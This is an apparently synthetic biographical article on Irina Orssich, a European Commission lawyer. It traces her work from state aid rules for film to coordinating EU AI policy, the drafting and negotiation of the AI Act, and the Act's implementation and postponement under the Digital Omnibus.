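# Irina Orssich and her work on AI policy at the European Commission

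## Education and early work on state aid for film

Irina Orssich is a German lawyer and an official of the European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union. She headed the sector for artificial intelligence policy in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission department for digital affairs. That department drafted the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since August 2024. Before she worked on AI, she was a competition lawyer who specialized in the public money that European governments give to film producers.

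Accounts of European legislation seldom mention officials of Orssich's rank. Commissioners present the proposals, and ministers and members of the European Parliament vote on them, but officials several grades lower write much of the text and help negotiate it, as they did for the AI Act. Tatjana Evas, a legal and policy officer, was a key member of the Commission's drafting and negotiating team for the Act, and her subjects included technical requirements and standards, according to Lexxion's *Tatjana Evas*, a profile on the legal publisher's website. Laura Jugel, who holds the same title, worked closely on preparing and negotiating the Act, according to *External expert*, a profile from the European Institute of Public Administration. A head of sector leads a team of officials at this level. The two profiles are evidence of what such officials did on the Act, but not of what Orssich did.

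### The Commission and its officials

The 27 Commissioners, known together as the College, lead the European Commission and take its political decisions. The permanent staff work in Directorates-General, departments that each cover a policy area such as trade, competition or digital affairs. Each Directorate-General is divided into directorates, labelled by letter, and each directorate into units, labelled by number. In the EUmatrix staff directory, for example, COMP.F.3 is the third unit of Directorate F in the Directorate-General for Competition (DG Competition). Some units also have sectors, teams that each handle one theme. The head of a sector usually reports to the head of the unit, according to *Head of Sector*, a page on the recruitment website EU Employment.

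Kilian Gross and Lucilla Sioli held the ranks above that level in AI policy until 2024. Gross was in charge of developing and coordinating AI policy at DG CONNECT, and Sioli was director for AI and digital industry. Both then moved to the Commission's new AI Office, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024).

The Commission has three tasks in EU law. It proposes new laws, which the Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) then debate and adopt, as the European Commission's *Law-making process* explains. It also sends staff to take part in the negotiations between those two institutions. Sabrina Küspert, for example, negotiated the AI Act for the Commission as a seconded expert, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's short biography, *Sabrina Küspert*. Once a law is in force, the Commission oversees how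 the member states apply it.

State aid control is part of this last task, but here the Commission has much more power than an overseer. State aid is public support for companies, and a government that wants to grant it must normally notify the Commission and wait for approval. The Commission makes the decision itself, without a vote in Parliament. Orssich's first documented work was in this field.

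### Legal training

Orssich studied law in Freiburg im Breisgau and European law in Saarbrücken, and passed the second state law examination in Berlin. These details come from Knowledge4Innovation's *Irina Orssich*, a profile from a Brussels forum on innovation policy and the fullest account of her education. OECD's *Irina Orssich* and TU Wien's *Irina Orssich* both mention a law degree and a postgraduate degree in European law, presumably the one from Saarbrücken. None of the three profiles gives a year.

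German lawyers take a first examination at the end of their university studies, then spend about two years in practical training with courts, prosecutors, public authorities and law firms before taking a second examination. Those who pass the second are eligible to become judges and to hold legal posts in the higher civil service. The same qualification is normally required to work as a prosecutor or an attorney. Germans call someone who holds it a *Volljurist*, a fully qualified lawyer.

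### The rules on film aid

The earliest dated record of Orssich at the Commission is from November 2005. Turkey had opened negotiations on joining the EU the month before, and the first step was "screening", in which Commission officials explained EU law to the Turkish side chapter by chapter. The session on competition policy took place in Brussels on 8 and 9 November, according to the Turkish Competition Authority's *Relations with EU*. The agenda, in the Turkish Directorate for EU Affairs' *Analytical examination of the acquis*, lists "Audiovisual production (Irina Orssich)" as the first day's last item on state aid.

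The same directorate's website has a set of her slides, *State Aid to Cinema and Audiovisual Production*. They are undated but very probably come from this talk, because the subject matches, the newest figures are for 2004, and the expiry of the film aid rules in 2007 appears under the heading "Looking forward". Orssich counted 998 feature films made in the EU in 2004. The average budget was €5.4 million in the fifteen older member states and under €1 million in the ten that had just joined. She estimated that the EU had 600 different aid measures for film, and called public support the primary source of finance. Her own figures are a little at odds with that last point. Public support in the older member states was €1.1 billion in 2002, and investment in film production there was €5.03 billion in 2004, so the public share was perhaps a fifth.

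The second document from these years is an article that Orssich wrote with Jérôme Broche, Obhi Chatterjee and Nóra Tosics for issue 1/2007 of the Commission's *Competition Policy Newsletter*. All four worked in Unit H-3 of DG Competition. *State aid for films* explained how the Commission had approached two large schemes, one British and one German, at the end of 2006. It carried the usual disclaimer that it did not necessarily reflect the official position. The issue's table of contents, reproduced by European Sources Online, lists it under "Opinions and comments" rather than with the reports on state aid cases. The four names are in alphabetical order, and the article does not indicate who did which part of the work. It is good evidence of what Orssich's unit did but weaker evidence of what she did personally, and it does not show that she handled either case.

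The legal starting point was Article 87(3)(d) of the EC Treaty, which the Maastricht Treaty had introduced. It allows the Commission to approve aid that promotes culture, as long as the aid does not harm trade and competition to an extent contrary to the common interest. In the 1990s the Commission applied the provision directly, scheme by scheme. Then a complaint led to a 1998 case about the French system. Orssich called this case the landmark for later decisions, and it became the basis for the Cinema Communication of 2001, in which the Commission published the criteria it would use from then on.

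The first criterion is general legality. An aid scheme may not contain conditions that break other rules of the Treaty. For example, a government cannot reserve the money for its own nationals. The second criterion is that the aid must go to a cultural product. The Commission left the definition of culture to the member states. It checked that the national authorities had a verifiable method for selecting cultural films, and it questioned the definition only when there was a manifest error.

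The next two criteria are numerical. A government may require the producer to spend up to 80% of the film's budget on its territory, which leaves the producer free to spend at least 20% in other member states without losing any aid. The aid may normally cover no more than 50% of the production budget. Broche and colleagues wrote that this cap preserves some ordinary commercial incentive and discourages governments from outbidding one another. Difficult and low-budget films are exempt from the cap, and each member state decides which films those are. A film in a language that few people speak might qualify.

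The last criterion rules out bonuses for specific activities, such as post-production, because a government that paid them would be using cultural aid to attract one part of the industry to its territory. The Communication covered only film production, but the Commission had begun to apply it by analogy to screenwriting, project development, promotion and distribution.

### The UK cultural test

The cultural product criterion had become harder to apply by 2006. The Commission had written the 2001 rules with governments in mind that supported a national film culture. Countries had since begun to use tax breaks to compete for large-budget productions, often for economic reasons. Broche and colleagues cited an industry-backed estimate that film contributed £3.1 billion to the British economy in 2004. They concluded from the legal basis that the Commission cannot approve aid under the Communication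 if nobody can argue that the aid goes to cultural activities.

The British scheme was worth £120 million a year. It gave film companies a higher tax deduction for certain production costs, and a company that made a tax loss could receive up to 25% of that loss in cash. To qualify, a film had to score 16 points in a "cultural test". The British authorities replaced the version of the test they had first notified with a new one in November 2006.

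| Section of the test | Original points | Revised points |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural content | 4 | 16 |
| Cultural contribution | 0 | 4 |
| Cultural hubs (studios, visual effects and similar work) | 15 | 3 |
| Cultural practitioners (where the people come from) | 13 | 8 |
| Total | 32 | 31 |
| Pass mark | 16 | 16 |

In the original version of the test, only the four points for cultural content concerned what was on the screen, and one of those was for dialogue in English. The other 28 depended on where the work took place and who did it. A film with all 15 points for hubs could pass without any for content if it earned one more for the origin of its cast. The test therefore could not guarantee that the money went to culturally British films.

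The revised version has 20 cultural points out of 31, and a film can now pass on those points alone. Sixteen of them depend on whether the film is set in the UK, how many of the main characters are British citizens or residents, whether the subject matter or underlying material is British, and how much of the original dialogue is in English. The other four are for cultural diversity, heritage and creativity.

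The Commission also considered the opposite extreme, a film with as little British culture as possible. Such a film could earn all 11 points for hubs and practitioners and the four points for English, which is weak evidence of British culture because so many films from elsewhere are also in English. Its total would be 15, one short of the pass mark, so it would need at least one more cultural point for its setting, characters, subject or cultural contribution.

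The test is still not demanding. Any film that passes must have at least five of the 20 cultural points, but four of those can come from the language. The Commission accepted the test because it asked only whether the content "could reasonably be found to be cultural" under the UK's own definition.

The German Film Fund, worth €60 million a year, raised fewer doubts. It paid direct grants to selected films, as a rule no more than €4 million each and in exceptional cases up to €10 million, so it was less attractive to very large productions. It also had a pre-test, which required a film to meet a minimum number of criteria for cultural content before its total score counted, including the points for production work in Germany. This avoided the weakness of the first British test, in which points for studios could make up for missing cultural content. The German definition of culture was broader,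 though, and included European as well as German settings and characters, adaptations of literary works and fairy tales, and films about artists or historical achievements.

### Doubts about the territorial rule

Broche and colleagues were more critical of the 80% rule, which both schemes satisfied. They accepted that some local spending may be necessary to keep skilled film workers in a country, but doubted that every cost in a film budget has to do with cultural skills, giving catering as an example. A producer who has to spend most of the budget in one place also cannot freely hire people or buy services elsewhere in the EU, and some producers wanted the conditions removed. When the Commission set the 80% limit in 2001, few member states had territorial conditions. By 2007 most new schemes had them, at or close to the maximum. Broche and colleagues asked how far the exception for culture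 should let governments support their national industries at the expense of the Treaty's fundamental freedoms.

They left the question open because the Commission was waiting for a study of the economic and cultural effects of these conditions. Orssich had already listed a study on territorialisation among the next steps in her slides. The review took far longer than planned. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the Commission had extended the 2001 rules a second time, to the end of 2009. The Commission did not replace them until 2013. Under the newer rules, a government may require local spending of up to 160% of the aid it grants. Nothing on record connects Orssich with that revision.

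### The years after 2007

Her profiles give only summary lines on her career between the 2007 article and her work on AI. Knowledge4Innovation, the OECD and TU Wien all mention earlier posts in the audiovisual sector and as a legal adviser on competition and state aid law. Only *Irina Orssich*, a profile by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, adds digital and regional development policies. No dated document shows her in any of these posts after 2007. The audiovisual work could be a separate job in audiovisual policy or simply the film aid cases in DG Competition.

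## From the White Paper to the AI Act, 2018 to 2024

Orssich was working on AI at DG CONNECT by June 2018. The Commission had published an AI strategy that April and then appointed a group of outside experts to help carry it out. The earliest dated document that connects her with AI is the European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which lists her among the attendees at the group's first meeting on 27 June.

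Her title changed several times over the next three years. In April 2019 she was a "Policy Officer", according to Eline Chivot's *European AI Strategies* (2019), the announcement of a panel discussion in Brussels. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, hosted the panel. When Orssich joined a webinar by the same host in March 2020, ITIF's *European AI Priorities Over the Next 6 Months* (2020) listed her as a "Senior Officer", while Chivot's *Event Recap* of the webinar listed her as "team leader AI". She was still a team leader on 17 June 2021, according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Transcript of the Background Discussion "Shaping the future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2021).

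TU Wien's speaker page for a series in which she lectured on 8 June 2021, nine days before the Berlin discussion, lists her as head of sector. That page may have been updated later, however, and "team leader" may have been an informal name for the same job. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Innovation Days*, an undated conference programme from after April 2021, also lists her as head of sector. She therefore led a team by March 2020 and probably had the formal title from about the middle of 2021.

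The conference programme lists her sector under Unit A2, the AI policy unit. Kilian Gross had headed the unit since January 2020, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* of him. But Chivot's March 2020 recap lists Orssich in a unit for "Technologies and Systems for Digitizing Industry". Either she moved afterwards or Chivot used an older name for the same unit.

### Coordinating AI policy

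ITIF's profile of Orssich describes her as "coordinating AI policies" and lists the Commission's AI work at the time: a plan with the member states, the expert group and its online forum, and two further expert groups, one on liability and one on labour markets. The profile does not make clear which of these she ran. The evidence is strongest for the plan with the member states, because *Event Recap*, Chivot's (2019) report on the Brussels discussion, describes Orssich as the person who coordinated AI strategies at DG CONNECT.

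The Commission released this Coordinated Plan in December 2018. It encouraged every member state to write a national AI strategy by mid-2019 and to work with it on common measures of AI adoption. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* gives the plan's spending target as at least €20 billion a year by 2030, from public and private sources combined. DG CONNECT could compare strategies, point out overlaps and offer EU money for joint projects, but it could not force a government to take part and had nothing like DG Competition's power over state aid. Nearly all member states have since adopted a strategy.

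At the Brussels discussion on 4 April 2019, Orssich argued that each government should first consider its own strengths and weaknesses to see where it needed to invest. She also thought that regulators could not decide on an ethical AI policy by themselves and had to involve governments and companies. The Commission's representative, who must have been Orssich because nobody else on the panel worked there, put the EU's own contribution to AI research at €1.5 billion over two years.

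None of the other speakers seems to have objected to coordination itself. Virginijus Sinkevičius, then Lithuania's economy minister, compared Europe to a football team that was already losing at half-time. Claudine Vliegen, a Dutch attaché, pointed out that many of the regulations AI would affect were European, so national strategies would mainly have a stimulating role. Finland and the Netherlands wanted any regulation to be flexible and not too prescriptive.

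The High-Level Expert Group had 52 members from universities, business and civil society, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). One half worked on ethics and the other on policy and investment. In its first year, according to the Commission, the group produced ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and 33 separate policy recommendations. The White Paper later included several of the seven requirements, such as human oversight and transparency, as possible legal duties.

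The European AI Alliance was an online platform where the experts could publish their work and anyone who signed up could comment on it. About a thousand people had joined by the first meeting. Some members argued there that ethical principles needed an accompanying legal framework to protect consumers, and the Commission agreed that putting the principles into practice would have to include legal protections. Members also asked for a list of national AI initiatives, and the Commission promised a joint meeting with the member states' own group. The Commission's minutes list Khalil Rouhana, Lucilla Sioli and Nathalie Smuha as the officials who gave the presentations. Orssich attended, but the minutes record no contribution from her.

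### The White Paper

The Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020. In a White Paper, the Commission sets out what it might propose and asks for comments before it writes a law. Gross's unit drafted this one, according to the European Internet Forum.

The Commission wanted compulsory requirements only for high-risk AI. It suggested that an application should count as high-risk only if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use was also likely to cause such risks. A hospital's appointment system would normally have stayed outside the rules because, although healthcare is a risky sector, a scheduling mistake will rarely hurt anyone.

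This test missed some uses of AI that can cause harm in any sector. Recruitment software can treat applicants unfairly, and remote biometric identification (recognizing people at a distance, for example by their faces) can threaten privacy. The Commission therefore treated both as high-risk regardless of sector.

High-risk systems would have needed suitable training data, proper records, clear information for users, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight. The Commission also suggested an assessment before these systems went on the market and a voluntary label for all other AI.

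Orssich spent much of the webinar on 25 March 2020 explaining the procedure. According to Chivot, she said that the consultation would run until 31 May, with no extension planned for now. The Commission would use hearings and meetings with experts to help assess how legal provisions would affect different groups, and it still planned to present a proposal in December. The pandemic had just begun, and Orssich thought the first priority was to explore how AI could help against the virus. She took no position on the voluntary label. The Commission was waiting for input from the consultation, the expert group and the organizations testing the group's checklist for its ethics guidelines.

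Magdalena Piech of the online marketplace Allegro, one of those organizations, objected that the vast majority of processes carried no high risk to fundamental rights, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already protected people where there was a risk. She wanted no further regulation of low-risk AI. Her position was close to that of the White Paper, which proposed only the voluntary label for low-risk AI. Sylwia Giepmans-Stepien of Google agreed with the Commission's general direction, but argued that not using AI also has risks and costs, especially in an emergency, and that the definition of high risk should take them into account.

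The consultation had closed by 15 July, and Orssich presented preliminary results at a third event. Chivot (2020) reported in *Event Recap* that the Commission had received 1,215 responses. Only 3% of respondents thought that existing law was sufficient, and 85% favoured some form of assessment before a system reaches the market. But only 43% agreed with the White Paper's central idea, that compulsory requirements should be limited to high-risk AI. These figures do not measure public opinion, since respondents chose to take part and people with a stake in the rules had more reason to answer.

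The objections in July were mostly about data and competitiveness. Renaud Vedel, who coordinated France's AI strategy, pointed out that the EU had written the GDPR before the current wave of AI, and that AI development depends on data. Janne Elvelid of Facebook wanted regulation to support the benefits of AI rather than obstruct them. The panel favoured a gradual approach to legislation. Orssich answered that the Commission was looking for gaps in the many laws that already covered AI. She added that the Commission recognised the need for a clear framework that promotes innovation, and mentioned controlled environments for testing. Vedel and Kees van der Klauw of the Netherlands AI Coalition supported her on this point.

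Chivot worked for the host and paraphrased Orssich throughout, so her reports are good evidence of the topics Orssich covered but weaker evidence of Orssich's wording. The July report also includes calls to relax the GDPR that Chivot did not attribute to a particular speaker.

### The proposal of April 2021

At the Commission, the officials in charge of a draft law write the legal text and an assessment of its likely effects, other departments comment on both, and the College adopts the result. The College adopted the AI Act proposal in April 2021, four months later than Orssich had expected. The Commission presented it together with a revised Coordinated Plan.

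Orssich (2021) explained the proposal in her lecture for TU Wien that June. The Commission had dropped the two-part test and instead specified which systems were high-risk. One group was safety components of products that already needed an independent check, such as medical devices and machinery. The other was stand-alone systems in eight areas:

- biometric identification and categorization
- critical infrastructure
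- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the justice system and democratic processes

The White Paper had treated recruitment software as an exception, but it was now an ordinary entry under employment. The requirements were similar to those in the White Paper, with a risk management process added.

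The Commission had also added outright bans, which the White Paper did not have. Orssich described four. The first was on subliminal manipulation that causes harm, such as an inaudible sound in truck cabs that pushes drivers to work longer than is safe. The second was on systems that exploit children or mentally disabled people in harmful ways, such as a talking doll that encourages a child to try dangerous challenges. The third was on social scoring, as when an AI system picks out children for social care because their parents missed a doctor's appointment. The fourth was on police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, with exceptions for finding victims of crime, preventing threats to life or terrorism, and pursuing serious crime. The police would need authorization from a judge or an independent authority.

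Most AI systems fell outside these categories. The proposal imposed a duty to inform people about chatbots and deepfakes, and placed no new obligations on the remaining systems. Nine days later, Orssich discussed the proposal with Philippe Lorenz of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank. She also spoke about the status of the Act at the Court of Justice's conference. These appearances show that she explained the proposal in public for the Commission, but they don't establish whether she wrote it.

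### Parliament, Council and the trilogues

While Parliament and the Council work on a proposal, Commission officials explain the text and comment on amendments at meetings of national experts in the Council and of committees in Parliament. The two institutions each settle a position and then negotiate with the Commission in trilogues. Commission officials have no vote there, but they suggest compromise wording and advise on whether it would work. Much of the detailed drafting happens in technical meetings between the political sessions.

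Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei led Parliament's work on the AI Act. In May 2022 they presented a draft report with a longer list of high-risk systems and the broadest possible definition of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. The Council announced its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's references.

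The largest change in these years was adding rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission's proposal had none. It classified systems by their intended purpose, but a large language model has no single purpose and can be used to summarize emails or screen job applicants. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Parliament and the Council then concluded that the Act had to deal with such models, Gabriele Mazzini of the Commission recalled in Samila's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an interview for IESE Business School. Parliament's committees added duties for developers of "foundation models", their term for these models, and passed their text by 84 votes to 7 in May 2023, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Act moves to plenary vote in European Parliament*.

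Parliament and the Council disagreed on how to regulate general-purpose AI. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose systems that might become part of high-risk systems, and it left the Commission to adjust the requirements later. Parliament wanted to regulate the underlying models before anyone built them into a product, with the requirements written into the Act itself. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators met on 24 October 2023 without finishing and set the next session for 6 December.

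The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains the compromise that the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, sent the member states on 28 November. All developers of general-purpose models would have to evaluate them, document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Codes of practice would set out the details, and a new AI Office within the Commission would supervise the rules.

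The negotiators found it difficult to decide which models belonged in the stricter group. The compromise set two thresholds: more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single calculations) in training, or at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Mazzini explained that computing power was the only somewhat clear criterion they had, because it reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data. An American executive order from October 2023, which also used computing power, was a key influence on their thinking. The adopted Act lowered the training threshold to a tenth of that in the November text.

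The last trilogue took 37 hours and ended on 8 December 2023 with a political agreement, according to Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). The negotiators kept the two levels of rules for general-purpose models and agreed on the bans and the exceptions for real-time facial recognition. They also agreed to let companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, with safeguards. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May.

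### Who drafted and negotiated the Act

The most specific evidence that Orssich helped negotiate the Act comes from Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. At a conference in Trier in September 2024, where both spoke, Bryson told the audience that, unlike Orssich, she had not been "one of the heroes in the room for the final 37 hours". The remark is in Bryson's chapter of the conference volume, *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg et al., 2025).

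Bryson was not there in December 2023, so her testimony is second-hand, but it is still fairly reliable. Orssich had spoken just before her at the conference and has a chapter in the same book, so she had good opportunities to correct a mistake. Bryson's remark places Orssich in the room but does not describe her role there. She could have been negotiating, advising Breton or checking the wording of particular articles.

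Antje von Ungern-Sternberg, one of the editors, wrote in the introduction that Orssich had coordinated AI policy for a considerable time and had been involved in the legislative process. That description would fit almost any official who worked on the file. The publisher's page for the book by Raue and colleagues is a little more specific and advertises contributions from people "directly involved in drafting and implementing the Act". Orssich is the only contributor with a Commission post, so this probably refers at least partly to her, but the text is promotional and names no one.

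Other officials have a much clearer claim to having drafted the Act. Samila called Mazzini its "chief architect and lead author". Yordanka Ivanova, a legal and policy officer in the AI policy unit, was on the team that drafted the proposal, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* of her. CPDP, a data protection conference, lists her as part of the "legal team" that wrote it and then followed the negotiations. Tatjana Evas was also on the drafting team and, according to the OECD, helped draft the 2021 revision of the Coordinated Plan. Speakers often supply such profiles themselves, but these agree with one another and are specific about the task.

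Orssich's profiles describe her as coordinating AI policy or heading the sector, with responsibility for its ethical, regulatory and socio-economic aspects, but none credits her with drafting. This is only weak evidence that she did not write any of the text, because the profiles are a few lines long and a head of sector might well review what others write. Still, her job title alone does not justify listing her as an author. No source shows whether Mazzini, Ivanova or Evas worked in her sector, and none connects Orssich with a particular article of the Act.

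Bryson's experience shows how hard it is to trace a provision to one person. She sent comments on the expert group's draft guidelines and on the White Paper, and a German official took her papers with him to the negotiations. She and Meeri Haataja then published a critique of the Commission's proposal, and she found that later drafts had adopted almost everything they recommended. But she did not claim the ideas as her own, because she had picked up many of them at events, in talks and on Twitter.

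## Explaining and applying the AI Act, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Eight weeks later, Orssich spoke about it at a conference of the Institute for Digital Law in Trier. The written version of her talk, "The AI Act – brief introduction", is the first chapter after the introduction in the volume that Raue and colleagues published on 21 August 2025. It is only three pages long, but it is the fullest account of the final Act published under her own name.

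In a footnote to the 2025 chapter, Orssich says the views are her own and not the Commission's. Her 2007 article on film aid carried a similar disclaimer, and in that article she and her co-authors questioned the Commission's 80% rule. The chapter contains no such criticism and stays close to the Commission's public description of the Act. It is good evidence of how a Commission official explained the law, but weak evidence of her personal opinion of it.

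Her talk seems to have covered more than the chapter. Joanna Bryson, who spoke next, mentioned that Orssich had just explained how anyone could comment on the documents that came before the Act. The chapter leaves out this history.

### What the Act requires

Orssich writes that the Act is meant to promote innovation and the use of AI while protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. She writes that its rules are proportionate to the risks and "do not go beyond what is necessary".

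The Act bans a small number of AI uses. Orssich's examples are AI that manipulates people to get around their free will, social scoring, and several uses of biometrics. In her 2021 lecture at TU Wien, she described four bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight that took effect in February 2025. The additions cover predicting whether a person will commit a crime, collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, recognizing emotions in workplaces and schools, and using biometric data to infer protected characteristics.

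Patricia García Majado, a legal scholar at the University of Oviedo, supports the aim of these bans but finds them vague and full of exceptions, according to the introduction to the volume by Raue and colleagues. The Commission has since published guidelines with practical examples. These can help clarify the bans, but removing the exceptions would require changing the law.

Orssich calls the rules for high-risk systems the core of the Act, giving medical devices and recruitment software as examples. Companies that supply such systems have duties including data governance, transparency and cybersecurity, and the systems must go through a certification process.

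Transparency rules apply to chatbots and deepfakes so that people know when they are dealing with AI. AI-generated content must also be detectable. "Light-touch" transparency duties apply to all general-purpose AI models, and risk management duties also apply to the most capable ones. The Act adds no new duties for all other AI systems, which Orssich describes as the vast majority. Existing law still applies to them, and their developers can sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

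The rules for general-purpose models are the main addition since her lecture *The New EU Proposal for AI Regulation* (TU Wien DIGHUM, 2021). The lecture's abstract also mentions regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can test new systems. Orssich does not discuss sandboxes in the 2025 chapter.

### From legal text to practice

Many of the Act's duties are too general for an engineer to apply directly. Lea Ossmann-Magiera and Lisa Markschies, researchers at Humboldt University in Berlin, show this for Article 10 in their chapter for Raue and colleagues. The article requires training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A system that diagnoses skin cancer therefore needs images of many skin types. The Act does not specify how many images of each type would be sufficient, or define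 which data practices are "appropriate".

Orssich expects technical standards to be important here. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume that its system meets the corresponding requirement unless there is evidence otherwise. A company can use other methods, but then it has to show that they are good enough.

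Codes of practice serve a similar purpose for general-purpose models. The AI Office draws them up with developers, scientists and other experts. Ossmann-Magiera and Markschies expected the first one in the first half of 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, six weeks before Orssich's chapter appeared. Signing is voluntary, and developers that do not sign must still meet the underlying duties.

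The third instrument, the AI Pact, was meant to cover the time before the Act's duties applied. The Commission launched it in May 2023, when the Act was still under negotiation. Orssich describes it as a combination of seminars by the AI Office on how to apply the Act and voluntary pledges by companies to meet some of its requirements early. Because the pledges were not legally binding, the Pact could do little about companies that were unwilling to prepare.

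According to the introduction to the Trier volume, David Restrepo Amariles of the business school HEC Paris argues that the Act depends heavily on companies assessing themselves. This gives them flexibility, but it also adds to their workload and may lead to uneven enforcement.

### The AI Office and the national authorities

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. Orssich dates the office's creation to February, when the decision took effect. The office is part of DG CONNECT and not a separate agency.

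As she describes it, national authorities supervise AI systems and the EU supervises general-purpose models. If a hospital in Austria uses a faulty diagnostic system, an Austrian authority normally handles the case. If the fault lies in a language model that companies across the EU have built into their products, the AI Office is responsible for the model.

The office also has to help the 27 member states apply the Act in the same way. The other tasks Orssich lists are setting up advisory bodies, developing tests for general-purpose models, deciding which models pose systemic risks, investigating possible infringements and preparing guidance. One of the advisory bodies, the Advisory Forum, had only just held its first meeting when the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) came out, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

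One year after its launch, the AI Office had more than 100 experts in six units, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. It later grew to 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, the Agence Europe figures were given in reply to a question about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models.

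### Mahler's criticism of the risk-based approach

Tobias Mahler, a law professor at the University of Oslo, doubts that the Act has a single, coherent approach to risk. In his chapter for Raue and colleagues, he counts at least 776 references to risk in the Act and its annexes and finds that the word's meaning shifts between them. Recruitment software, for example, counts as high-risk under Article 6 because of its purpose, but Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before selling it. Even if the software complies with the Act, an authority can still intervene later if it "presents a risk".

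The three judgments are less contradictory than they look, because they concern different questions and are made at different times. Passenger aircraft are a dangerous kind of machine, yet each one must be safe enough to fly, and a regulator can ground it if a problem appears later. But Mahler is right that using one word for all three judgments is confusing. He suggests a neutral label for the high-risk group, such as "Category A systems".

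Mahler has another objection that bears more directly on Orssich's claim about necessity. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This works for a surgical robot, because engineers can use past failures to estimate how often it will injure a patient, but much less well for discrimination or a loss of personal autonomy. Mahler finds no tables or estimates of either probability or severity behind the list of high-risk uses, and concludes that the list owes more to political negotiation than to systematic assessment. If he is right, there is no good way to check whether the rules go further than necessary.

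The best reply uses Mahler's own distinction between risk regulation, which tries to reduce harm, and risk-based regulation, which tries to keep legal burdens in proportion to risk. The high-risk category serves the second purpose. Legislators draw many such lines by judgment, and Mahler calls the aim of proportionality commendable. Orssich can also point out that the Act imposes no new duties for most AI systems. Her statement is therefore a fair description of what the legislators were trying to do, but she offers no evidence that they succeeded.

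Mahler also criticizes the pyramid that EU institutions usually use to illustrate the Act. The European Commission still writes that the Act defines four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Mahler points out that, of these, only "high-risk" is a category in the legal text, which also has a separate category for general-purpose models with systemic risk. This criticism largely doesn't apply to Orssich's chapter. She groups AI systems by the rules that apply to them, without using the pyramid or the labels "unacceptable", "limited" and "minimal".

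Bryson has a different complaint about proportionality. She and her co-author Meeri Haataja wanted checking to increase gradually with risk instead of jumping at a fixed threshold. She concedes that companies seem to prefer fixed levels because they want to know their obligations in advance.

She is more relaxed about the cost. An American think tank had claimed the Act would cost a company about €2 million a year, but Haataja, who has run software companies, put the figure at roughly €80,000 to €200,000. Both estimates are for the Commission's original proposal. Parliament later added requirements that Bryson considered extremely costly, including human rights assessments in hiring, and she thinks some of them survived. Complying with the final Act therefore probably costs more than Haataja estimated.

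### Where the general-purpose rules came from

Orssich writes that the EU developed its rules for general-purpose models in light of global discussions, and gives the G7's principles and code of conduct as an example. Bryson is much more critical, writing that concerns about generative AI were "shoehorned into the Act in the mayhem of 2023". She rejects the claim that nobody had thought about systems like ChatGPT before, and suspects that large companies wanted expensive rules to keep smaller competitors out. Ossmann-Magiera and Markschies also describe Article 53, which sets out the basic duties for these models, as a last-minute addition.

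The dates support part of each account. Parliament's committees added duties for foundation models in May 2023, before the G7 published its principles and code on 30 October, so the G7 texts cannot be the reason Parliament wanted such rules. They could well have influenced the final version, because Parliament and the Council agreed on the two tiers later, in the trilogue that ended on 8 December. "Last-minute" is a little too strong for the subject as a whole, because the Council's position of December 2022 already covered general-purpose systems.

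Bryson thinks the result of the late addition is appropriate because the costs fall only on very large companies. That is roughly true of the stricter tier, but smaller developers of general-purpose models also have documentation duties. She was much more worried by a proposal, which she attributes to Parliament, to limit the entire Act to the few biggest companies. She cites Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, as an example of how much harm a small company can do. Overall, she views the EU's approach favourably.

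### The Digital Omnibus

The timetable Orssich gave for the AI Act in her August 2025 chapter was out of date within a year. She expected the Act to apply in full from August 2026, two years after it entered into force, with a later date only for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. The Advertising Information Group reported that the Council had formally adopted the law by early July 2026, just before the original deadline.

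| Part of the Act | Date in Orssich's timetable | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, with a short extension for some existing systems |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
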